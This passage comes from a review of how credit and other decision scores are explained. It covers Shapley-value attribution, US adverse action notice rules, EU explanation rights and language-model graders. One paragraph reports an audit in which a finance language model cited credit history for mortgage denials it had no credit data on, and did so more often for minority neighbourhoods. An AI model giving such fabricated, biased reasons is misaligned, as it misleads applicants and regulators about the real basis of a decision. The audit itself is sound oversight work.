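- The marginal definition draws the absent values from a population, ignoring the applicant's other values, and averages the outputs.
- The conditional definition draws them only from people who share the applicant's values on the factors that are present.
- Counterfactual definitions draw them from cases with a different outcome, such as accepted applicants.

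A feature's marginal contribution is the average of its fixed-reference contributions over the population. If the three references in the table above were the whole population, the multiplying model's marginal contributions would be about 2.67 and 2.

Sudjianto and Burakov's comparisons with applicants who narrowly passed are counterfactual in this sense. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* also describes a version based on searching for changes to the applicant's own record that would alter the outcome, and notes that the search is slow and its results vary a lot.

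An invented example shows how much the explanation depends on the definition. A lender gets reports on each applicant from two credit bureaus, A and B, which always agree on whether the applicant has missed a payment. Half of all applicants have missed one. The lender's model gives 10 risk points if bureau A reports a missed payment and 0 otherwise. It does not use bureau B's report. The lender accepts only applicants who score 0. The table explains the score of an applicant who has missed a payment.

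| Definition of "absent" | Both absent | Only A present | Only B present | Both present | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference with no missed payment | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Marginal | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Counterfactual, using accepted applicants | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The marginal and conditional rows differ only where bureau B's report is present and A's is absent. Under the marginal definition, the analyst draws A's report from the whole population, so the average score stays at 5. Under the conditional definition, the analyst looks only at people for whom B reports a missed payment. A reports one for all of them, so the score is 10. Bureau B therefore gets half the credit, although the lender could delete B's report without changing any score.

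The marginal definition also has a weakness, because the analyst must run the model on combinations that never occur, such as a missed payment at B and none at A. Suppose a second model reads only B, and a third reads both and gives 5 points for each. All three models give every real applicant the same score. The marginal contributions of A and B are 5 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 5 for the second, and 2.5 and 2.5 for the third. The conditional contributions are 2.5 and 2.5 for all three. The marginal breakdown therefore distinguishes the models only by how they score combinations that no real applicant has.

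Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two definitions are guaranteed to agree only when the factors are independent of each other, which they rarely are in a credit file. They propose a checklist for published breakdowns, on the principle that readers need to know the assumptions as well as the amounts.

Readers cannot tell from the name "SHAP" whether the values are conditional or marginal. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, but then simplified the calculation by assuming that the factors are independent, which makes it the marginal calculation. TreeSHAP has two versions. According to Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, one version computes marginal contributions, and the other, which follows the training cases down the branches, roughly approximates conditional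 ones.

Conditional contributions are also much harder to estimate. Chen, Covert and colleagues explain that if an analyst needs people who are exactly 5.879 feet tall, the data may contain only the person in question. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this problem in a model of diabetes progression trained on records from 442 patients. When they added a tiny amount of random noise to the data, every value became unique, and all ten factors received identical contributions even though the model used only three of them. Analysts can instead group people with similar values or train a second model to fill in the missing information, but then the breakdown also depends on how well the grouping or the second model works.

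### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither definition is better in general. Marginal contributions are true to the model, since any factor it does not use gets zero. Conditional contributions instead reflect the statistical relationships among the factors, which makes them true to the data.

They tested the first idea on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's factors once by marginal contributions and once by conditional contributions. Then they set up to ten of the top factors to the population average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking.

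That result is nearly true by construction. In a model that is a sum, a factor's marginal contribution equals the change in the score from setting that factor to its average, so ranking factors by marginal contribution must put the largest changes first. The test does confirm that conditional contributions can direct people to factors the model doesn't use, but it doesn't show that a real applicant could change one factor without changing the others.

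For the second idea, Chen, Janizek and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal one because it gave credit to genes that the model had left out. However, a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes did about as well with marginal contributions. It took seconds to train, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

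The disagreement is sharpest over fairness. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an analyst checking that a model doesn't use a certain factor. The model doesn't, but the conditional breakdown assigns the factor a large amount, so the analyst wrongly concludes that the model is sensitive to it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues see a use for the same result, because a model that never uses a sensitive factor directly may still depend on it through correlated factors. A conditional breakdown can reveal this, although a simple check of the correlations could too.

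Both arguments are sound because they concern different claims: that the model takes this factor as input, and that the score carries information about it. The first is false, but the second may well be true. An auditor has to decide which claim is at issue before choosing a definition. Even the right definition may not show whether the model is fair. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that explanations computed after the fact cannot certify that a model treats groups alike.

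The marginal definition seems the better choice when an applicant asks why a particular model gave them their score, which is the ordinary case. A breakdown that lists a factor the model never read would mislead the applicant about what to correct or contest. The conditional definition suits researchers who want to learn about the world, but they also need to interpret the results with care. *Feature salience* (2026) disputes the common assumption that a factor with a large contribution must be informative about the outcome, and concludes that the factor's salience drives the size of its contribution instead.

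### What the impossibility theorems prove

People often use a breakdown to predict what would happen if a factor changed. The best-known theoretical results on this are in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024).

Suppose a model scores risk from credit use alone, giving 10 points to a reference person who uses 20 percent of their limit and 15 points to an applicant who uses 50 percent. The contribution of credit use is +5, because it depends only on the scores at those two end points and not on how risk changes between them. If risk rises steadily from 20 to 50 percent, cutting use to 45 percent would lower the applicant's score to about 14.2. If risk instead climbs to 18 points at 40 percent and then falls steadily, the same cut would raise the score to 16.5.

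Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of factors. Their theorem covers every method that meets two conditions. The contributions must add up to the difference between the score and the reference, which they call completeness, and the method must treat each factor's term separately when the model is a sum, which they call linearity. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions. For any behaviour near the applicant and any contribution, there is a model that has both.

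Nobody can therefore reliably tell from a factor's contribution alone whether increasing the factor would raise or lower the score. Any rule for guessing has one guaranteed accuracy for models where the score would rise and another for models where it would fall. The two add up to at most 100 percent, which tossing a coin also achieves. The same limit applies to telling whether a small change in the factor would affect the score at all.

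The theorem assumes that the factor varies more or less continuously, that some of the reference cases lie outside the range of changes the question is about, and that the model comes from a class that includes piecewise linear functions, as the class of moderately sized neural networks does. The theorem does not apply when the reader knows that the model is linear, because the contributions then determine the model's behaviour.

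Some later papers misstate the result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that it shows no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, but Shapley values satisfy both. The theorem limits what a reader can infer from such contributions, but they still correctly divide the difference in score.

The theorem also covers only the worst case, so it does not show how often the contributions mislead for real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They changed one factor at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the contributions had predicted how the model responded. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the case sometimes did much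 better on tabular data, but not on images. The networks were small, and they did not test boosted trees, which many lenders would use.

The most practical alternative is to test the model directly. Someone who wants to know what happens at 45 percent credit use can run it with that value. For harder questions, more runs give a better answer. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to any of ten factors, with no false alarms and a better than 90 percent chance of catching a real effect, provided its output cannot change too abruptly. This is easy for auditors with access to the model but impossible for applicants who have only the printed breakdown.

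### When a breakdown is informative

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a breakdown adds for someone who already knows the score. They call an explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions on other cases that the score alone leaves open. This requirement is easy to meet, and they present it as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

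In the latest version, from November 2026, they prove that marginal Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The contributions depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can produce the outputs that a given breakdown requires and still make any predictions at all on a finite list of other cases. Collecting more breakdowns doesn't help, as long as their number is finite.

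In an additive model, the marginal contribution of a factor is exactly the height of its curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average. Günther and colleagues show that although this breakdown is as accurate as possible, it is still uninformative if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, because a reader cannot infer anything about a curve's height at nearby values from its height at one value.

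Shapley values become informative if the reader knows that the tree's depth is limited. Lenders do limit the depth of their trees, but the guarantee is weak for large models. A tree of depth *K* has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, and the proof works by considering more cases than that. Five hundred trees of depth 6, added together, can amount to a single tree of depth 3,000. Günther and colleagues suggest giving readers extra information with the breakdown, such as how complex the model is or how stable its output is near the case. For example, a lender could tell a refused applicant how far each factor could move before the score changed noticeably.

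The work discussed so far takes the trained model as given. Caraker and colleagues study what happens when a lender retrains it. They consider rankings of factors by overall importance, not breakdowns of single cases. They prove that when factors are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once match each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of factors in order. They checked the core proof by computer. They also found unstable rankings in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. In their example, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are closely correlated. If the model were trained 20 times on the same data, each factor might rank first about half the time.

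To address this, they average the contributions over 25 or more separately trained models, which makes reversals rare and leaves interchangeable factors tied. The average is useful to a lender that wants to know which factors matter for predicting default in general. It is less suitable for explaining a refusal, because only one of those models scored the applicant, and that model's contributions may differ from the average.

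## From contributions to stated reasons: what notices and the law require

US law entitles refused applicants to a few reasons in words, such as "length of credit history", rather than a list of contributions. The lender sends these reasons in an adverse action notice, and if it starts from a score breakdown, it has to choose which lines to report and what to call them.

### The duty to give principal reasons

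Congress created this duty to explain in its 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Shanklin and colleagues, having to give reasons should make creditors less likely to discriminate, and should show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve their application or correct an error. The duty also applies when a creditor closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*). The creditor must either state its reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them.

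Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over from the Federal Reserve in 2011, sets out the details (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)*, 2011). A post on a bankers' forum, *Reg B Adverse Action*, quotes the passage that says it is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score or that the creditor followed its internal standards. For example, a lender could not simply tell an applicant that they scored 62 points and needed 70.

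The official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even one whose link to credit risk may be unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. The creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Creditors do not have to give a fixed number of reasons, but according to the interpretation, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

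A score breakdown is the right source of reasons for a refusal only if the score decided the case. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the officer looked at the same factors. If the score falls in a middle range that leads to neither approval nor refusal, and the officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the creditor must name that fact. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the creditor to disclose the "key factors" behind a credit score, but the creditor cannot rely on those factors as its reasons for refusal.

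The words "actually scored" also make conditional Shapley values risky for notices, because these values can attribute part of a score to a factor that was not an input to the model, as in the example of the two credit bureaus. A notice that cited such a factor would violate the rule.

### Two accepted ways to choose

The CFPB gives two example methods for choosing reasons. In the first, the creditor finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who narrowly passed. The second method uses the average for all applicants instead. Any other method that gives substantially similar results to either one is also acceptable.

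The table shows the results of both methods for the applicant who scored 62. The average for applicants who just passed is invented, like the rest of the example.

| | Payment history | Debt | Length of history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 30 | 12 | 20 | 62 |
| Average of those who just passed | 31 | 13 | 27 | 71 |
| Difference | −1 | −1 | −7 | −9 |
| Average of all applicants | 24 | 15 | 18 | 57 |
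| Difference | +6 | −3 | +2 | +5 |

The first method gives length of credit history as the main reason. The second can give only debt, because the applicant is above average on everything else. Both notices would comply, and the lender would not have to state in either one which comparison it made. An auditor checking a notice needs to ask for the method as well as the score.

Both examples require each factor to have its own score, as on a scorecard. Factors in a model with interactions do not have separate scores, so the lender needs another method.

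### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues, who worked in model risk at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for such models. The bank later applied for a patent on it, according to Shanklin and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. Group factors that measure nearly the same thing.
2. Choose an approved reference.
3. Divide the difference in log-odds of default between the applicant and the reference, using Shapley values.
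4. Report the groups with the largest contributions.

To demonstrate it, Nair and colleagues simulated 50,000 credit-card customers with ten factors each and trained a neural network to predict default. They refused anyone whose predicted risk was above 25 percent. They used the 75th percentile of each factor as the reference, which gave a predicted risk of 1.6 percent. They then explained two refusals, with predicted risks of 29.4 and 85.8 percent.

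| Group | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Past-due accounts | 0.000 | 4.476 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0.000 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Credit use | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| Total | 3.242 | 5.915 |

The first applicant's notice would list length of credit history and number of recent inquiries. The second applicant's notice would list past-due accounts and length of credit history.

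The grouping matters most for the second applicant. Three of the ten factors concern late payments, and without grouping they contribute 1.850, 1.712 and 0.984. These and length of credit history, at 1.565, are the four largest contributions, so a four-reason notice would list much the same reason three times. Grouping keeps the model from scoring implausible mixtures, such as the applicant's count of past-due accounts with the reference's amount past due. It also cuts the number of combinations to score from 1,024 to 32.

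But a group's contribution does not always equal the sum of its factors' contributions. The three late-payment factors contribute a total of 4.546 when treated separately but 4.476 as a group. Grouping them also raises the contribution of credit history from 1.565 to 1.785, although that factor is unchanged. The choice of groups can therefore affect the order of the reasons. Grouping also does not determine how to word a reason. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a large contribution from revolving credit does not show whether to name a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

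Nair and colleagues also restrict the kind of model a lender should use. For example, its predicted risk should never fall as the number of late payments rises, because then the reasons would make no sense. They also object to models whose predictions jump, including ordinary scorecards with bins, since two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of a jump. The first restriction is well founded, but the second is less convincing as a way to avoid unexplainable refusals, because any pass mark separates some nearly identical applicants, however smooth the model.

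An applicant in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation shows what the first restriction prevents. The applicant's oldest account was 294 months old, compared with an average of 81 months in the comparison group. Yet file age contributed +0.40 to the applicant's risk, second only to delinquency, because Sudjianto and Burakov had built the simulation so that, among heavy users of credit, people with young files were less risky. A notice that gave delinquency and "length of credit history" would accurately name the two largest contributions. The applicant would almost certainly take the second to mean that the history was too short, and the official interpretation does not require the lender to say otherwise.

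### How far away the reference should be

Nair and colleagues say their method works with any approved reference, and discuss several. Lenders commonly use a profile with the best or nearly the best values, but medians may be more reasonable. For the applicant, the best reference is the nearest point at which the model would approve the loan, or the nearest one reachable by changing only the factors the applicant can control. But that reference differs from one applicant to the next, which is harder to explain to customers.

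Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the pass mark. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and the CFPB's first example uses people who just passed as the reference. The applicant also needs to know how the application fell short of qualifying, and a comparison with an excellent borrower does not show this.

The published figures support them. The limit, a 25 percent risk, is −1.099 in log-odds. The first applicant in the demonstration was at −0.876, only 0.22 above the limit, while the reference was at −4.117. About 93 percent of the difference the procedure divided up therefore lies below the limit, where the lender approves everyone. The breakdown mostly explains why this applicant was not an excellent risk, and the reasons the applicant narrowly failed could be different.

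Sudjianto, a co-author of the Wells Fargo paper, has since studied this choice with Burakov. In their simulation, switching from random to more similar references changed the leading factor for 32 percent of refusals, but each factor's overall share changed much less. Delinquency was the leading factor in 57 percent of refusals with the random group and 51 percent with the similar group, while revolving credit rose from 26 to 33 percent. An auditor who checked only how often each reason appeared would miss most of the changes, because many of them cancel out across applicants.

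### When two factors count only together

Even with a suitable reference, the largest contributions may not be the most useful reasons. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

Shapley values split the joint effect equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each, and a notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries instead. But correcting either credit history or credit use alone would remove the whole joint effect and lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice would. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

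Suppose the applicant is 3.5 above the limit. Correcting credit use would be enough for approval, while correcting delinquency alone or inquiries alone would not.

One could instead rank factors by how far the score would fall if the applicant corrected each one alone, but this method fails in an opposite case that Shanklin and colleagues describe. There, the penalty applies if either credit history or credit use is bad, so when both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing. The table again assumes a penalty of 4.

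| Factor | Shapley contribution in both cases | Fall if corrected alone, penalty needs both | Fall if corrected alone, penalty needs either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The two models give this applicant the same breakdown, although the applicant would need to do different things under each. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would leave out the largest penalty in the second model. In the first model, it would list credit history and credit use, but correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4, because the second correction adds nothing. Correcting delinquency and one of the interacting factors would lower the log-odds by 7.

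Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither ranking is right in general. The Shapley ranking fits if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the difference. The regulation does not require that reading, and the purpose of helping applicants improve or correct their files weighs against it.

A lender could reduce the problem by treating strongly interacting factors as one group. Credit history and credit use would then together contribute 4 in both models and come first on the notice, with delinquency second. Nair and colleagues group factors that are correlated, so grouping by interaction would be an addition to their procedure. The notice would also need a sentence explaining whether the applicant has to correct one factor or both. The law does not require this explanation, but the lender can easily find the answer by running the model.

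### Tests of tools that generate reasons

The lending platform Upstart and the software companies Fiddler and H2O.ai have described or sold alternatives to Wells Fargo's procedure. In 2023 FinRegLab, a US research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess to test tools of this kind. Shanklin and colleagues note that these tests used different criteria for judging the reasons. A tool that does well in one test may therefore fail an auditor's test.

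Language models raise a more basic problem, because they can write a reason without calculating any contribution. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) describes an audit in which language models decided on real mortgage applications and chose denial reasons from a list of codes. The researchers gave each model two versions of an application, one in a mostly White neighbourhood and one in a mostly minority neighbourhood. The applications contained no credit information, but Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model trained for finance, still cited credit history. It did so more often for the minority neighbourhood in 7 of 15 combinations of state and group. In Georgia, the rate was 52.6 percent for Black neighbourhoods and 45.9 percent for White ones.

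It is unsettled how Regulation B applies to reasons that a language model generates, but citing credit history would be hard to defend if the model had no record of it, because it cannot have been a factor "actually considered". An auditor can catch this error by comparing each stated reason with the list of inputs.

### US law at the end of 2026

The CFPB clarified in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that creditors must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents, including these circulars. The SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses, says in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, points out in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory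 Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the bureau did not question the documents' content. Another NCLC article (2025) explains how lawyers can still use them in court.

The withdrawal did not change the statute or the official interpretation, so a lender with a complex model owes applicants the same reasons as before. A breakdown alone does not meet this duty, because the lender has to pick out the principal reasons and describe them specifically. A printout with 23 lines would leave that work to the applicant, even though it would include amounts, which the law does not require in a notice.

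The CFPB then amended Regulation B, in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The main change removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful for its unequal results, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* argues that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act, according to *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

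Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept both the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Notices can therefore still serve their original purpose of discouraging direct discrimination. But an auditor's breakdowns may show that an apparently neutral factor accounts for many more refusals in one group than in another. The regulation no longer treats that pattern as a possible violation, so how much it matters under the Act depends on the courts.

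Colorado's amended AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires different information. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has also adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

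A breakdown alone would not satisfy these requirements either. A list of the four largest contributions omits most of the data, and a grouped breakdown can hide an incorrect figure. The applicant whose credit use was misreported would be better off in Colorado, where the bank would have to show that figure even if it was not among the reasons.

### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars long disagreed about whether this right required explaining the individual decision or only describing the system in general.

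The Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 in February 2025. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes the facts. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract because of a poor credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer later obtained a score from the same firm that indicated very good credit, but could not find out how the firm had calculated the first one. The firm claimed that the calculation was a trade secret.

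The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to concise and intelligible information about the relevant procedure and principles the firm had applied to the personal data to reach its result. A firm cannot simply refuse by citing trade secrets. If trade secrets are at stake, a court or authority has to balance the customer's interests against the firm's.

Radtke stresses in *Right to explanation* that publishing the algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Court suggested explaining how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. A list of Shapley contributions does not show this, so it would probably not be enough. A complete table of points for an additive score comes closer because a reader can look up the effect of each change. The firm would also have to explain the threshold and where the data came from.

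Scholars disagree about how much technical detail the judgment allows people to obtain. Bauer and colleagues think people could in principle obtain the model's learned parameters, if these help them understand and contest the result. The commentary *Dun & Bradstreet* reads the judgment as excluding in-depth technical information and calls it a Pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest AI decisions, partly because the balancing procedure is burdensome. Radtke takes a middle position, that a court may allow limited disclosure, for instance by examining the algorithm without showing it to the other party. The disagreement matters most to an auditor acting for a refused applicant, because the auditor may need the model itself to check whether the explanation is true.

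The judgment applies only where Article 22 does, but the Court had already interpreted that article broadly. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, it held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if the score plays a determining role in what follows, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) explains. A credit bureau therefore cannot avoid the duty just because a bank makes the final decision.

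### Credit and high-risk AI

The new Consumer Credit Directive is more specific about loans. Member states have had to apply their national versions since 20 November 2026. When a creditor uses automated processing of personal data to assess someone's creditworthiness, Article 18(8) gives the consumer a right to human intervention. That right includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also express their view and ask for a review. Bauer and colleagues quote the directive's introductory text, which adds that the explanation should include the main variables.

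A breakdown could supply the main variables and perhaps part of the logic. A creditor that sent only a breakdown would not satisfy Article 18, because a breakdown does not describe the risks of the processing, such as errors in the data, and cannot replace a person who reviews the case.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in areas such as employment, education, public benefits and credit, if they rely on a high-risk AI system and significantly affect a person. That person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A score breakdown may help explain the main elements, but it does not explain the system's role, because it does not show whether an official could overrule the score or how often officials do so.

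Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so scholars disagree about how much it adds. Radtke thinks the 2025 judgment leaves it limited scope, mainly for explaining the system's role. AlgoSoc thinks it adds more, because many decisions are only partly automated. For example, if a public agency uses an algorithm to select people for officials to investigate for fraud, the GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 could. An organisation might still escape the duty by arguing that its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and is not high-risk. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* examines cases from across the EU and finds that GDPR disputes have raised questions about scope, content and the balancing of interests that the AI Act also leaves open.

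Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, on which the article depends, so the current text of the Act may give different dates.

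## Sub-scores produced by language models and combined by a rule

Some decisions rest on material that isn't divided into separate fields, such as an essay, a résumé or a suspicious computer program. An organisation can have a language model grade this material against stated criteria, a role researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". In the simplest design, the model also gives the overall verdict. In other designs, the model supplies only the sub-scores or some structured claims, and ordinary software computes the total with a fixed formula. The breakdown then records the actual calculation, as a scorecard does, but the numbers that went into it came from a language model.

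### A malware score computed outside the model

Choi (2026), in *MARS*, describes a system of this kind that labels programs as benign, suspicious or malicious. It works in four steps:

1. Ordinary software collects evidence about the program, such as the functions it imports, the text it contains and its digital signature.
2. A language model reads the evidence and returns a list of claims. Each claim has a short statement, one of 11 categories and a severity from 1 to 5.
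3. A scoring policy outside the model multiplies the weight of the claim's category by a number for its severity (0.55, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5).
4. The policy adds up the results and compares the total with two thresholds.

The table applies Choi's weights to an invented program.

| Claim | Category | Weight | Severity | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports functions often used to inject code | Suspicious API usage | 2.2 | 4 | +2.75 |
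| Contains a command to restart itself at login | Persistence candidate | 2.0 | 3 | +2.00 |
| Contains an unfamiliar web address | Network indicator | 1.0 | 2 | +0.75 |
| Has a known publisher's signature | Benign indicator | −1.5 | 3 | −1.50 |
| Total | | | | 4.00 |

Deleting a claim changes the total by exactly the amount on its line. But if the model produces two claims that state the same fact, the policy counts that fact twice.

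Choi tested six language models and set separate thresholds for each, using 197 programs reserved for this purpose. With GLM-5.2, a program is labelled "suspicious" from 3.025 and "malicious" from 6.05, so a program with a total of 4.00 is suspicious. The same total would be "benign" with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose lower threshold is 6.1, and "malicious" with Qwen3.5-397B, whose upper threshold is 3.5. A reader therefore needs to know which model made the claims to interpret a total.

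### What an auditor can replay

Choi recalculated the labels for 9,456 stored sets of claims, and all of them matched the originals. For 2,366 of these sets, the provider had already withdrawn the language model that produced the claims. An auditor can therefore check the calculation without access to the model.

Readers can also use the stored claims to check what a different policy would have decided. The version of MARS set up for regular use has another policy, which considers the model's stated confidence and adds points from fixed rules. On the same claims, the two policies agreed on only 49.5 percent of the labels. Choi chose the category weights by judgment instead of fitting them to data, so the policy needs as much scrutiny as the claims.

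The stored record does not include the model's reason for giving the first claim a severity of 4. At a severity of 1, the claim would have added 1.21 instead of 2.75, and the program would have been classified as benign under GLM-5.2's thresholds, with a total of 2.46. The program would also have been classified as benign, with a total of 2.50, if the model had filed the same claim under "capability hint", which has a weight of 1.0. The model could write a justification for the severity, but that text might not be faithful either.

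An auditor who can still run the model can at least measure how stable its claims are. Choi ran three of the models ten times on identical evidence. With GLM-5.2, only 16 of 30 Windows programs got the same label in all ten runs. The policy was the same in every run, so all the variation came from the claims.

Labels in the record can also mislead. MARS has an optional second pass in which a language model marks whether the evidence supports each claim, and the software stores "supported" as "verified". In the version Choi tested, no person had checked the claims and the policy ignored the mark, but a reader who saw "verified" might assume that a person had checked the claim or that it counted for more.

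Separating claims from policy made all six models less accurate than when they labeled the program directly, by between 3.7 and 20.9 percentage points. When Choi then removed some of the telltale fields from the evidence, the share of malicious programs that raised an alert fell by 29.2 points with claims and by 10.0 with direct labels.

An accurate label also does not show that the claims are true. A conventional classifier that saw only five superficial facts, such as file size and whether the program was signed, reached a balanced accuracy of 93.6 percent on Windows programs, compared with an average of 79.0 percent for the claims. Choi did not have experts check the claims, so an auditor would need to compare them with the program.

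### Separate judgments or one impression

A judge's overall impression of an essay may influence all five of its sub-scores, even though listing them separately suggests five separate judgments. Researchers who study human raters call this the halo effect. If the effect is strong, a low mark for grammar may only reflect a poor overall impression of the essay.

The most detailed evidence comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study whose hypotheses and analysis were on record before data collection. Twelve language models from four providers each graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model graded every essay three times, each time giving up to 200 points for each of five competencies in a single response.

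Good writers tend to do well on several criteria, so correlated sub-scores alone are not evidence of a halo. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each sub-score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. The residual is the actual sub-score minus the predicted one. If a judge's residuals for grammar and argument tend to rise and fall together, its assessment of one is probably affecting its score for the other.

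The average correlation between residuals was .264, ranging from .15 to .49 across judges. At .264, one residual accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in another. By this measure, the sub-scores overlap somewhat but are far from duplicates.

The planned comparison with people used trained raters who had graded two sets of English essays. The raters' average was .148, and the judges exceeded it by .116, barely more than the .10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the judges and the human raters had graded different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli later had the models grade the English essays on the human raters' criteria and analysed all the scores together.

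| Essay set | Language models, range | Language models, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. However, the same human raters had scored between .00 and .26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the models, so the measure depends heavily on which other raters are included. The later check was also not in the original plan. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether language models show more halo than people. For someone reading a breakdown, the size of the effect matters more than the comparison with people, because halo makes a sub-score less informative even if a human rater would have shown just as much.

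Severity is a more serious problem when the total has to reach a pass mark. On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient and most severe judges differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays. The judges' correlations with the human scores were all between .47 and .56, so a developer who checked only correlations would not notice this difference. When Sunkavalli applied a pass mark of 600 to the scores from one of the severe judges, 56 percent of all essays failed even though they passed on the human scores. Adjusting the judge's scores with 100 human-graded essays cut this to 10 percent, but another 16 percent then passed even though they failed on the human scores.

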